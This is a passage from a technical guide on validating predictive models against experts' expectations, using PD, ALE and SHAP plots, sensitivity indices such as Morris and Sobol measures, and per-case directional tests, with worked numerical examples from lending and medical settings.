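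In the example, the bin edges are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the lowest bin contains the cases at x1 = 1 and x1 = 2. Moving either case from x1 = 1 to x1 = 2 raises its prediction by 1. In the next bin, the prediction for the case with x2 = 3 rises from f(2,3) = 2 to f(3,3) = 3, and in the last bin, the prediction for the case with x2 = 4 rises from 3 to 4. The ALE curve is therefore 0, 1, 2, 3, rising by the same amounts as the predictions for the real cases.

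Both curves are correct, but they measure different things. The PD curve averages the model's predictions over all 16 combinations of an observed x1 with an observed x2. If a case such as (1,4) ever arrives, the model will return 10. The ALE curve measures the effect of small changes around the cases in the data, so the 10s don't affect it. It doesn't show how the prediction for any one case would change over the whole range. The curve rises by 3 between x1 = 1 and x1 = 4, but the prediction for (1,1) would rise from 1 to 10.

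Molnar and colleagues describe methods like partial dependence (PD) as true to the model but not to the data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* advises against PD when inputs are highly correlated, which is sound advice for someone who wants only one curve. A validator can draw both a PD curve and one that stays close to the data. A large gap between them is a reason to check how the model behaves away from the data and whether such cases could occur in use.

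An older alternative, the marginal plot, averages the predictions for the cases near each value of the input. It avoids impossible combinations of inputs, but it mixes in the effects of every input correlated with the one plotted. In the four-case example, the marginal plot for x2 is 1, 2, 3, 4, the same as for x1. The ALE curve for x2 is correctly flat, because moving x2 by one step from its real value never changes the prediction. The loan officer in the previous section, who remembered high earners defaulting more often, was likewise recalling an average that mixed in the effects of correlated inputs.

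Apley tested the curves on 50 generated datasets, each with 200 cases, two strongly correlated inputs, and an outcome of x1 + x2² plus noise. Apley trained a small neural network on each dataset, and the networks predicted about as well as the noise allowed. On every dataset, the ALE curves were close to the true straight line for x1 and the true parabola for x2, while many of the PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. The networks' predictions were similar near the data but differed away from it, which is another example of underspecification.

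ALE also takes less computation than PD. It needs two predictions per case regardless of the number of bins, while PD needs one per case for every grid value. For a model of income based on US census data for 30,162 people, each ALE curve took about 9 seconds to compute on Apley's laptop, and each PD curve took about 9 minutes. The ALE and PD curves were nearly identical for that model, so correlated inputs do not always cause problems.

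Like PD, ALE averages over cases, so opposite effects can cancel out. For f = x1·x2 with x2 unrelated to x1, both curves for x1 are flat. If x1 and x2 are normally distributed with a positive correlation, the PD curve stays flat but the ALE curve becomes U-shaped, because x2 tends to be positive when x1 is high and negative when x1 is low. Apley considers it unclear which curve is more meaningful and recommends looking at the interaction itself whenever it is strong.

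A two-way ALE plot shows the interaction between two inputs after subtracting each input's separate effect. In the census model, the prediction for 75-year-olds rose by about 0.6 between 35 and 80 hours of work a week when the separate effect of hours was included, although the interaction term fell by 0.5. A reader who looked only at the interaction plot could wrongly conclude that longer hours lowered a 75-year-old's predicted chance of a high income.

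### Models whose curves are exact

A generalized additive model (GAM), such as the one that Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data, needs none of these calculations. Its score is

score = b + s₁(x1) + s₂(x2) + … + s_p(x_p)

where b is a constant and each s is a curve that the training procedure has fitted to one input. To see the effect of moving age from 40 to 60, the validator subtracts the height of the age curve at 40 from its height at 60. The answer is the same for every patient, so no average can conceal a disagreement, and it stays exact for combinations that never occurred. PD and ALE curves computed on the score match these curves, apart from a constant.

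If the model also has terms for pairs of inputs, as the pneumonia model did, the age curve shows only part of the effect of age, and the validator has to add the pair terms that involve age. The score is often the logarithm of the odds. A rise of 0.5 on that scale multiplies the odds by about 1.65, as in the earlier example of a larger loan, so the change in percentage points depends on the starting risk. The validator has to convert such a curve before comparing it with an expectation in percentage points.

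The curves describe exactly how the model behaves, but not necessarily how the inputs affect the real outcome. When inputs are strongly correlated, training may attribute one input's effect to another.

### Plots of Shapley attributions

A Shapley attribution is a share of one prediction. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Let F(W) be the average prediction when the inputs in the set W have the values of the case in question and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. In the form given in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023), the attribution of input j is

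φⱼ = Σ_W [ |W|! (p − |W| − 1)! / p! ] · [ F(W and j) − F(W) ]

where p is the number of inputs, |W| is the number of inputs in W, and the sum covers every set W that leaves out j. In words, fix the inputs one at a time, note how much the average prediction moves when j's turn comes, and average over all possible orders. A case's attributions add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction. The exact calculation is slow with many inputs, so most people use a family of faster methods called SHAP.

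An attribution plot, also called a SHAP dependence plot, shows each case as a dot, with the case's actual input value on the horizontal axis and that input's attribution on the vertical axis. Dots at the same input value but different heights indicate an interaction. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) describes a mortality model in which people with the same systolic blood pressure had quite different attributions for it. Colouring the dots by age suggested the reason, and a further calculation confirmed that an interaction with age accounted for most of the spread. An ICE plot can also reveal an interaction, but it doesn't show how much the input contributed to each person's actual prediction.

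In a hospital study, *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021), the average attribution for a stroke severity score followed the partial dependence curve almost exactly, and both showed the risk of a bad outcome increasing from a score of three. The eighth most important input was the ratio of two blood proteins, which the clinicians had not expected to matter. Experts may not have listed an expectation for an input like that, so they should discuss it before seeing its curve.

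Attributions can mislead when inputs are correlated. As *FINCH* (2025) warns, the joint effect of two correlated inputs may go to one of them or be split between them. The four-case example shows how. The average prediction for the real cases is 2.5. For the case (1,1), fixing x1 alone gives 5.5, which is the PD value, fixing x2 alone gives 5.75, and fixing both gives 1. With two inputs there are only two orders, so the attribution of x1 is

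½(5.5 − 2.5) + ½(1 − 5.75) = −0.875

The same sum for every case gives the following.

| Case | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 | Prediction minus 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | −0.875 | −0.625 | −1.5 |
| (2,2) | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| (3,3) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| (4,4) | 0.875 | 0.625 | 1.5 |

The plot for x1 rises, as the experts expected, but by 1.75 instead of 3. The plot for x2 also rises, even though small changes in x2 don't change the prediction for any real case. The model would therefore appear to violate an expectation that x2 has no effect.

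### How much of the model the curves capture

If a set of curves describes a model well, adding them up should roughly reproduce its predictions. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, used this as a test on 13 real datasets and four types of model. They measured how much of the variation in a model's predictions on new cases each set of curves reproduced. PD curves reproduced 70%, ALE curves 71%, and curves drawn through SHAP attributions 80%. The difference between PD and ALE was too small to distinguish from chance. When they rescaled each curve to fit better, all three methods reached 81 or 82%. The one-input curves therefore still missed nearly a fifth of the variation in predictions, probably in large part because of interactions between inputs.

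When inputs are independent, the sum of the PD curves is provably the best possible summary of this kind. In simulations with independent inputs, SHAP did slightly worse than PD, so its lead on real data depends on correlated inputs. SHAP also isn't necessarily the best method for checking an individual input. In the four-case example, the ALE curves and the attribution curves both reproduce all four predictions exactly, but for x2, only the ALE curve is flat.

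The stretching step gives the validator an easy warning sign. With independent inputs, no PD curve should need stretching, and in the simulations it improved the fit by at most 0.4% and made it slightly worse for random forests. When every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.85, stretching improved the fit by 4 to 7% for models built from decision trees, and by 38% and 59% for two types of smooth model, one of them a neural network. Selbæk and Hammer suspect that smooth models produce more extreme predictions away from the data, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, there is more reason to distrust PD curves when the model is a neural network.

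### Errors in the curves themselves

PD and ALE curves are estimates, and their accuracy depends on the data that the validator uses to compute them. In March 2026, Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, published the first full analysis of these errors. They compare the computed curve with the curve that the true relationship would give, and split the average squared error into

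(model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance

Model bias is how wrong models from the same training procedure are on average. Model variance is how much the curve changes when the developers retrain on a fresh sample. The two estimation terms would remain even if the model were perfect. Estimation variance is how much the curve changes when the validator computes it from different cases. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n for PD and roughly in proportion to K/n for ALE, because each step of the ALE curve uses only the cases in one bin. For ALE and centred PD curves, it disappears if the model has no interactions involving that input. Estimation bias is a systematic gap between the computed curve and the model's own true curve. For PD it is zero on held-out data but may not be on training data. ALE has some estimation bias because it uses bins, particularly if any are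 empty.

Practitioners disagree about which data to compute the curves from. Some use the training data because there is more of it, while others prefer held-out data because the model may have overfitted, meaning it has learned accidental details of the training cases.

Heiß and colleagues tested both on simulated data, so that they knew the true curves. They used three formulas: a short one with two inputs correlated at 0.9, a standard test function, and an equation from physics for the interference of waves. Each dataset had 1,250 or 10,000 cases and included two irrelevant inputs. The models were GAMs with pair terms and boosted trees (many small decision trees added together), each in a well-tuned version and a deliberately overfitted one. The researchers computed the curves in three ways:

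- They trained on all the cases and used the same cases for the curves.
- They trained on 80% and used the other 20% for the curves.
- They used five-fold cross-validation. This trains five models, each without a different fifth of the data, computes each model's curve on the fifth it has not seen, and averages the five curves.

The whole procedure was repeated 30 times with new data. The next table gives the total variance (model variance plus estimation variance) for one input of the standard test function, using boosted trees and datasets of 1,250 cases.

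| Curve and model | Training data | Held-out data | Cross-validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| PD, well tuned | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.019 |
| PD, overfitted | 0.086 | 0.112 | 0.046 |
| ALE, well tuned | 0.034 | 0.094 | 0.030 |
| ALE, overfitted | 1.025 | 4.660 | 0.657 |

Computing the curves on the training data added no noticeable bias, even for overfitted models. Curves from held-out data were less stable, especially for ALE, mainly because the held-out set was only a quarter the size of the training set. Cross-validation usually gave the lowest variance, and it helped most with overfitted models. A separate experiment used between 10 and 1,000,000 cases and no fitted model. For an input without interactions, the estimation error of ALE dropped sharply once there were as many cases as bins.

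Heiß and colleagues conclude that computing curves from training data is safe in practice and often preferable, and that cross-validation is a good choice when the model may be overfitted. They tested only two types of model with few inputs and did not study data that differ from the training population.

The advice on cross-validation doesn't fully suit a check before deployment, because Heiß and colleagues count every departure from the true relationship as error, including the model's own mistakes, which a validator is trying to find. A cross-validated curve averages five other models, so it can hide a fault in the one the lender is about to use. The validator should judge the final model by its own curves, computed from the training data or any other large, relevant sample, and use the cross-validated curves to see whether retraining would be likely to change the result.

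### Reading a plot

A histogram or a row of tick marks under the curve shows how many cases lie near each value. A sudden drop in risk above an income of 300,000 means little if only three applicants earned that much. Correlated inputs also need a scatter plot, which can show combinations missing from the data. For example, there may be many old patients and many patients with high heart rates, but no old patients with high heart rates. Molnar and colleagues warn that a correlation coefficient near zero doesn't prove that two inputs are unrelated, since it measures only straight-line relationships.

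**The grid should use quantiles.** Many programs space the grid values equally by default. If one applicant earns 2 million, 20 equal steps from zero are each 100,000 wide, and almost every applicant falls within the first. Quantiles put the same number of cases between neighbouring grid values. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, uses 20 quantile intervals for its ALE curves. Because a quantile grid has few points at the extremes, the validator should add any values named in a written expectation.

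**Plots should include uncertainty bands, with a label identifying which of the two kinds is shown.** Recomputing the curve on many random resamples of the cases, with the model kept fixed, shows how precisely the curve describes this model. Retraining the model each time shows how much the relationship would change with new training data. Molnar and colleagues trained a random forest on 100 cases in which one input had no effect, and a single PD curve was misleading until they added the curves from repeated training.

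The standard error of a change between two points on a PD curve is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the change across the n cases. Suppose that raising income from 30,000 to 60,000 lowers the predicted risk by an average of 1.5 percentage points over 400 applicants, with s = 2. The standard error is 2/√400 = 0.1, so a 95% band for the average reduction is about 1.3 to 1.7 points. This band applies only to the average. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the predicted risk may well rise for some applicants, so the ICE curves belong on the same plot.

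The wording of a written expectation determines which plot can test it. The loan example in the previous section allowed risk to fall after a further missed payment for at most 2% of applicants, a percentage that only ICE curves can show. The statement that extra income matters more at 20,000 than at 80,000 concerns an average, so the validator can test it with a PD curve and check the result against ALE. The statement about loan size and income concerns an interaction, so it needs a two-way plot or separate curves for each income level.

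The validator should make this comparison before asking anyone to explain the shape. In *TWICE*, Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia (2026) drew PD and ALE curves for a model of Portuguese wages. Predicted wages rose with age and then levelled off, as economists would expect. Economists also expect larger firms to pay more, but that effect disappeared once the model accounted for other worker and firm characteristics. The researchers suggest that large firms pay more because they employ more skilled workers and have other features associated with high wages. This is plausible, but firm size is correlated with those features, so the model may have attributed part of the effect of size to them. A validator who had listed "larger firms pay more, other things equal" as an expectation would record a mismatch and note that the explanation came after the plot.

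## Measuring how much each input matters

A model with 60 inputs has 60 curves, too many to study closely. Experts may also have views about which inputs should matter most and which should not matter at all, and no single curve can test those views. Sensitivity analysis scores each input by how strongly the predictions depend on it, so a validator can compare the ranking with the one the experts wrote down.

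Engineers developed most of these methods for computer simulations, some of which are so slow that they can be run only a few hundred times. In a simulation, the spread of an input usually represents uncertainty about its true value. A lender normally knows an applicant's income, so in a lending model the spread of income represents differences between applicants, and the index for income measures how much of the variation in predicted risk comes from those differences.

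### Changing one input at a time

The simplest measure is the local derivative, the slope of the prediction at one chosen case x*:

∂f/∂xᵢ at x* ≈ [f(x* with xᵢ raised by h) − f(x*)] / h

where h is small. This takes one run of the model for the case itself and one more for each input. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014), in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures*, point to a faster technique that obtains every derivative for at most four to six times the cost of a single run, however many inputs there are. But the slope applies only near x*. It is also useless for models built from decision trees. Their predictions move in steps, so the slope is zero almost everywhere even when an input matters a great deal.

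One-at-a-time analysis uses larger changes. The validator starts from a typical case, moves one input across its range, puts it back, and does the same with the next. The following model shows what can go wrong:

f = 2x1 + x2·x3

The three inputs are independent and uniformly distributed on [−1, 1]. A validator starts with all three at zero and varies one at a time. Moving x1 from −1 to 1 raises the prediction from −2 to 2. Moving x2 across its range changes nothing, because x3 is zero and so the product of x2 and x3 stays at zero. Moving x3 also changes nothing, because x2 is zero. The validator would conclude that the model ignores x2 and x3, but if x3 were 1, moving x2 across its range would change the prediction by 2.

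The method also leaves most combinations of inputs untested. With three inputs, every point it can reach from the centre lies within an octahedron that fills a sixth of the cube of possible cases. With five inputs, the share is below 1%. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, report that most studies still use local or one-at-a-time analysis. The reasons they give include a lack of skills or resources and a reluctance to find out how uncertain a model's results are.

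### Morris screening

Global methods vary all the inputs over their full ranges. The cheapest common one, which Max Morris published in 1991, repeats one-at-a-time changes from many random starting points:

1. Divide the range of each input into a few levels, for example four.
2. Choose a random combination of levels and run the model.
3. Move one input by a fixed step Δ, run the model again, and divide the change in the prediction by Δ. The result is an elementary effect.
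4. From the new point, move the next input, and continue until every input has moved once.
5. Repeat the whole procedure r times.

With d inputs this takes r(d + 1) runs. The validator then computes two numbers for each input from its elementary effects E:

μ* = average of |E|

σ = standard deviation of E

A large μ* means the input strongly influences the output. A large σ means the input's effect varies from place to place, because the curve bends or other inputs change the effect. Morris originally averaged E with its sign, which lets positive and negative effects cancel. In the example, the elementary effect of x2 equals the current value of x3. With starting points spread evenly over the whole range, the signed average is zero, but μ* is 0.5 and σ is about 0.58. For x1, every elementary effect is 2, so μ* is 2 and σ is zero.

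*A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) cites a recommendation of 4 to 10 repetitions. Iooss and Lemaître used five repetitions, a total of 45 runs, on a simple flood model with eight inputs. Five inputs, including the river's flow and the height of the dyke, affected how far the water rose above the dyke. The other three, the length and width of the river stretch and its upstream level, had no influence on either the water level or the cost, so the researchers fixed them for the rest of the analysis.

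Morris screening is good at finding inputs that hardly matter, but σ does not distinguish a nonlinear effect from an interaction between inputs. The large step can also miss a narrow feature, such as a spike in predicted risk between the ages of 64 and 66.

For smooth models, Kucherenko and Iooss recommend averaging squared derivatives over the whole range instead. If each input is independent, uniform and rescaled to run from 0 to 1, then

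total index of xᵢ ≤ average of (∂f/∂xᵢ)² / (π² × variance of f)

where the total index, defined below, is the share of the variance that involves the input. In the example, the bound for x2 is 0.094, close to the true value of 0.077. For x1 it is 1.12, which is no help because an index cannot exceed 1. A small bound therefore shows that an input is unimportant, but a large one doesn't show that it is important.

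### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, divide up the variance of the predictions. The first-order index measures the effect of one input on its own, and the total index adds every interaction that involves it:

Sᵢ = Var[ E(f | xᵢ) ] / Var(f)

Tᵢ = E[ Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ) ] / Var(f)

The first-order index Sᵢ is based on how much the average prediction varies across values of xᵢ. Tᵢ is based on how much predictions still vary when every other input is held fixed, averaged over the cases. When inputs are independent, the average predictions used for Sᵢ are the heights of the partial dependence (PD) curve, so Sᵢ is zero if the curve is flat.

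In the example, each input is uniform on [−1, 1] and so has a variance of 1/3. The term 2x1 therefore has a variance of 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, and the product x2·x3 has a variance of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. The total variance is 12/9 + 1/9 = 13/9.

| Input | Change in f when moved alone from the centre | Morris μ* | Morris σ | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12/13 | 12/13 |
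| x2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 1/13 |
| x3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 | 1/13 |

The first-order indices add up to 12/13, and the remaining 1/13 is the interaction between x2 and x3. This interaction counts towards the total index of each input, so the total indices add up to 14/13. If the first-order indices of independent inputs add up to 1, the model has no interactions.

A full breakdown has a term for every combination of inputs, which means 1,023 terms for 10 inputs, so most people compute only the first-order and total indices. An input with a total index of zero can be dismissed if the inputs are independent, but a first-order index of zero is not enough, as x2 shows.

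Computing the formulas directly would need one loop of runs inside another, roughly N² runs for a sample of size N. A scheme developed by Andrea Saltelli and others avoids the inner loop. Puy and colleagues describe it as follows:

1. Make two tables, A and B, each with N random cases and one column per input.
2. For each input i, make a copy of A and replace column i with the same column from B. Call this table Aᵢ.
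3. Run the model on every row of A, B and each Aᵢ.
4. Estimate the indices, with each sum running over the N rows:

Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σ f(B)·[f(Aᵢ) − f(A)] / Var(f)

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(Aᵢ)]² / Var(f)

Suppose one row of A is (0.5, 0.2, −0.6) and the same row of B is (−0.3, 0.8, 0.4). The prediction for the row of A is 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Replacing x2 with B's value, 0.8, gives 1 − 0.48 = 0.52. Half the squared difference is 0.065, and its average over many rows approaches 1/9, the part of the variance that involves x2.

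Computing Sobol indices for a model with d inputs and a base sample of size N takes N(d + 2) runs, or N(2d + 2) if the validator also wants an index for every pair of inputs, according to *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022). Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating one input's index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs, although evenly spread "quasi-random" samples sometimes cut this by a factor of ten. For a model with 12 inputs, *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) puts the minimum at 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as Morris screening needs. The difference matters for a slow simulation, but most credit or medical risk models can make 14,000 predictions in seconds, so a validator can often skip the screening and compute Sobol indices straight away.

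The indices depend on how widely the inputs vary. If x2 in the example ran from −3 to 3, its total index would rise from 1/13 to 3/7, even though the model's formula would not change. The validator should therefore draw cases from the population on which the lender will use the model. Puy and colleagues also warn that variance can be a poor summary when the output is very skewed. Predicted risks are often very skewed, so a few applicants with very high predictions can dominate every index.

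### What correlation breaks

The scheme above fills each column independently, so if the real inputs are correlated, it creates the same unrealistic cases as a PD curve. The validator can avoid this by drawing each input from the values that are realistic given the others, but then the indices are no longer shares of the variance.

*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss and Prieur, 2017) gives a simple case in which the model is f = x1 and ignores x2, but the two inputs are normally distributed with correlation ρ. The first-order index of x1 is 1 and that of x2 is ρ², because knowing x2 helps to predict x1. The total index of x1 is only 1 − ρ², because x1 varies less once x2 is fixed. With ρ = 0.9, the unused input has a first-order index of 0.81, and the only input the model uses has a total index of 0.19.

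Shapley effects are one response to this problem. They use the same weighted average as the Shapley attributions in the previous section, but they divide up the variance of all the predictions instead of explaining one prediction. The function F(W) in that formula becomes

c(W) = Var[ E(f | inputs in W) ] / Var(f)

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1, even when inputs are correlated. When inputs are independent, each interaction is split equally among the inputs involved, so the effects in the worked example are 12/13, 1/26 and 1/26.

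When inputs are correlated, Shapley effects also split what the inputs have in common. In Iooss and Prieur's case, x1 gets 1 − ρ²/2 and x2, which the model doesn't use, gets ρ²/2, or 0.405 when ρ = 0.9. Statisticians call this "Shapley's joke". *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues, 2022) introduces an alternative that also adds up to 1. It weights the possible orders of the inputs unequally, so that an unused input gets zero.

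| Measure, for f = x1 and a correlation of 0.9 | x1 (used) | x2 (not used) |
|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 1 | 0.81 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.19 | 0 |
| Shapley effect | 0.595 | 0.405 |
| Proportional marginal effect | 1 | 0 |
| ALE-based importance, as a share of the variance | 1 | 0 |

Whether a positive value for an unused input is a flaw depends on the expectation being checked. Suppose x2 is marital status and the law forbids its use. The zeros correctly show that the formula does not contain it. The 0.81 shows that predictions still differ systematically with marital status because x1 is a proxy for it, which a compliance officer also needs to know. *Shapley effects and proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2023) recommends computing both measures in its title, which would reveal this difference.

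When inputs are correlated, an input can have a total index near zero even if the model uses it. For example, if the model uses two nearly identical inputs, both have total indices near zero. To check that an input has no effect, the validator should change only that input in many real records. Any change in a prediction proves that the model uses the input.

### Importance from accumulated local effects

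In *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, Zhu and Apley (2025) build importance measures from the local differences in prediction used to compute accumulated local effects (ALE) curves. The main importance of an input is the variance of its ALE curve over the cases in the data. Averaging the differences within bins can hide interactions, so for the total importance they keep the individual differences separate. In the simplest version, they sort the differences in each bin by size. They join the smallest difference from every bin into one curve, the second smallest into another, and so on, and shift the curves so that they all cross zero at the same point. The total importance is the variance across all these curves. If the input has no interactions, the curves coincide and the total importance equals the main importance. In the worked example, the method gives the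 same results as the Sobol indices.

Like ALE curves, these measures are quick to compute. On a laptop, the slowest version took about 3 seconds per input for datasets of 10,000 to 17,333 cases, while Shapley values took 12 to 40 minutes.

These importances need not add up to the variance of the predictions, and Zhu and Apley argue that they shouldn't. Suppose f = x1 + x2, where both inputs have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.9. The inputs nearly cancel, so the predictions have a variance of only 0.2, and any method that divides this variance between the inputs will assign each a small importance. The ALE-based importance of each input is 1. If the correlation disappears after launch, the variance of the predictions will rise to 2, which a validator who relied on the small importances would not have expected.

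In one test, Zhu and Apley trained 100 neural networks, each on a new sample of 200 cases with two almost identical inputs that should have mattered about equally. Averaged over the 100 networks, every method came close to the right answer, but in individual networks the two inputs could get quite different scores. In the worst case for each method, the two Shapley measures were 0.689 and 0.005, while the two ALE measures were 0.202 and 0.379.

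In a second test, a neural network, boosted trees and a random forest were about equally accurate on 10,000 cases. The data came from a formula in which x1 and x2 mattered equally, x3 mattered less, and x4 had no effect. The ALE-based totals reproduced this order for all three models, but the Shapley measure ranked x3 first for the random forest. Zhu and Apley attribute this to the forest's poor predictions for unrealistic cases, which matter only if such cases can occur in use. However, the ALE measure sorts by size, which turns random roughness in a model's predictions into an apparent interaction, and it gave x4 a value of 0.213 for the forest. A slower version that joins differences from similar cases reduced this to 0.041.

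Comparing main and total importance can reveal an input that matters mainly in combination with others. Zhu and Apley's neural network predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington from ten inputs. The input for whether it was a working day ranked fifth in main importance, at 0.09, but second in total importance, at 0.56, behind the hour. An interaction plot showed that this was because predicted rentals peaked at the morning and evening rush hours on working days but not on other days. Someone who expected working days to matter and checked only main importance would have wrongly recorded a mismatch.

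### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses when one input becomes uninformative. The analyst shuffles that input's values among the cases, runs the model again, and compares the errors:

importance of xᵢ = error with xᵢ shuffled − error with the original data

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance for random forests in 2001. Unlike the measures above, it needs the true outcomes, and it can be zero for an input that strongly affects predictions without improving them. Suppose the outcome is x1 plus noise, but the model has learned f = x1 + x2, where x2 is independent of everything else and has the same variance as x1. Half of the variance in predictions comes from x2, so its sensitivity index is 0.5. Shuffling x2 replaces one set of irrelevant numbers with another, so the average squared error stays the same and the permutation importance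 of x2 is zero, even though the model has learned an effect that x2 doesn't have.

In the pneumonia data, by contrast, asthma did predict survival, so shuffling it would probably have made predictions slightly worse, and the analyst would have classed it as a useful input. Permutation importance is a good way to decide which inputs are worth collecting, but a poor test of whether the model depends on the right things.

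Shuffling also creates unrealistic cases when inputs are correlated. Shuffling only among similar cases reduces this problem, but then an important input can score near zero because the others already carry most of its information.

### Sensitivity to modelling choices

All of these measures treat the trained model as fixed. Asking whether a conclusion is "sensitive" can also mean asking whether it would hold under different choices of data, method or assumptions. Puy and colleagues consider checking this essential when a model informs policy, because everything learned from a model depends on those choices.

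The validator can test this by retraining the model. For a loan model, combining two ways of filling in missing incomes, three training periods and four random seeds gives 24 versions. If missed payments rank first in all 24 but years at current address ranks anywhere from second to ninth, the data don't determine how much address matters. Its index in the final model may be calculated exactly and still result from arbitrary choices made in training, like the differences between the kidney models that D'Amour and colleagues trained. A broader exercise called sensitivity auditing covers questions about whether the lender should be predicting default at all.

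### Comparing the ranking with the expected one

Experts can rarely put 60 inputs in exact order, but they can sort them into groups, such as major, moderate, minor and none. They need to know that an index measures how much an input matters over its usual spread in the population, not the effect of changing it by a set amount. Two more missed payments may raise an applicant's risk a lot, but if nearly everyone has a clean record, missed payments will have a low index.

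The table shows an invented result for a loan model. The validator drew the inputs independently.

| Input | Expected importance | First-order index | Total index | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | Major | 0.42 | 0.54 | None needed |
| Income | Major | 0.05 | 0.10 | Look for an error or a correlated input that carries its effect |
| Loan amount | Moderate | 0.12 | 0.21 | None needed |
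| Years at current address | Minor | 0.24 | 0.24 | Plot the curve and find out what address stands in for |
| Hour of application | None | 0.00 | 0.08 | Find the interaction |
| Order of joint applicants | None | 0.00 | 0.00 | Confirm by swapping them in real records |

Before acting on a difference, the validator should check that it is larger than the sampling error, for example by recomputing the indices on random resamples of the runs. A single score for overall agreement between the two rankings is not much use, because a good score can hide one serious mismatch.

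If an input's index is surprisingly high, reviewers should check whether the input carries information that the model will not have, or should not use, in deployment. Staff may have filled in the field after the outcome was known, or the input may stand in for something the law forbids using. A code such as 999 for a missing value can also inflate the index by stretching the input's range. If none of these applies, the experts may have underestimated how much the input matters.

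When an input's index is surprisingly low, the validator should first compare it with the total index, in case the input works mainly through interactions, and then check the input's spread. If a lender has always rejected people with low incomes, income may vary too little among its customers to have a high index. If the spread is normal, the validator should next check for a mistake in units and for a correlated input that the model is using instead.

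Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, describe engineers who begin with a global analysis to find the dominant inputs and check that the model is physically realistic, and then examine particular regions and cases. That order is sensible for prediction models too, as long as low-ranked inputs still get further checks. If a yes-or-no input shifts the prediction by δ in every case that has it, and a share q of cases have it, it contributes q(1 − q)δ² to the variance. A condition that 1% of patients have and that shifts their predicted risk by 10 percentage points therefore contributes 0.99, and ranks below one that half of them have and that shifts it by only 3 points, which contributes 2.25. The index also doesn't show the direction of an effect. Asthma would have had the same index whether the pneumonia model raised the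 predicted risk or lowered it by the same amount, so any input with an expected direction needs its curve checked, whatever its rank.

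## Testing individual predictions against stated expectations

The expectation that one more missed payment never lowers the predicted risk applies to every applicant, so an average such as a partial dependence (PD) curve is not enough to tell whether the model meets it. Suppose a validator adds one missed payment to each of five applications and reruns the model, with these invented results.

| Applicant | Risk before | Risk after | Change in points |
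|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0% | 6.5% | +2.5 |
| B | 7.0% | 9.0% | +2.0 |
| C | 3.0% | 4.8% | +1.8 |
| D | 12.0% | 10.5% | −1.5 |
| E | 9.0% | 8.9% | −0.1 |

The average predicted risk rises from 7% to 7.94%, as the experts expected, but a missed payment would lower the predicted risk for applicant D. The share of predictions that fail can be far larger than one in five. If the risk rises by 20 percentage points for 10% of applicants and falls by 2 points for the other 90%, the average still rises by 0.2 points. The validator therefore has to test cases one by one and count the failures.

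### Turning an expectation into a test

A directional test compares a model's prediction for a case with its prediction for the same case after changing a single input. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. When they can't say what the right output is, they check whether two outputs relate to each other as expected.

*Testing Monotonicity of Machine Learning Models* (Sharma and Wehrheim, 2020) gives a small example with five past loan decisions, each listing the applicant's income, number of children and length of current contract. In these records, a longer contract always goes with an equal or larger loan. A decision tree reproduces all five decisions. But it grants a childless applicant with an income of 30,000 a high loan if the contract length is 9 and only a medium loan if it is 10.

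The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose the cases. A random sample of recent applications gives a failure rate that applies to the lender's own customers. Unusual cases that the validator picks by hand need a separate count.
2. Change one input by a realistic amount, along with any inputs that must change with it.
3. State the permitted response, including a tolerance. With the 0.2-point tolerance from the earlier loan table, applicant E passes and D fails.
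4. Count the failures, and record the largest one and what the failing cases have in common.

A very small change to an input may have no effect on the prediction of a model built from trees. A large change can skip over a reversal, because going from no missed payments to three may raise the predicted risk even if going from one to two lowers it. Testing several changes from each case reduces both problems.

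A model that does not use missed payments would pass the test that missed payments never lower the predicted risk, whoever the applicant is. If the experts are sure that missed payments matter, the validator needs a second test that requires them to raise the predicted risk by a minimum amount.

### Choosing cases in which the input decides the outcome

In 1993 Bench-Capon published an experiment on an invented welfare benefit, which Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, repeated with modern neural networks and more data. The benefit helps pensioners with the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. An applicant has to meet six conditions:

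- be at least 60 (women) or 65 (men)
- have paid at least four of the last five contributions
- be the patient's spouse
- not be absent from the UK
- have no more than about £3,000 in capital
- live less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an outpatient

The researchers generated applicants from these rules, added 52 irrelevant inputs, and trained networks on up to 50,000 cases. The networks classified about 99% of ordinary test cases correctly.

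To find out whether the networks had learned the rules, the researchers built test sets of 40,000 cases each. In one set, age and sex alone decided the answer, because every applicant met the other five conditions. In another, the answer depended only on distance and type of patient. These tests showed that the networks had not properly learned the first and last conditions.

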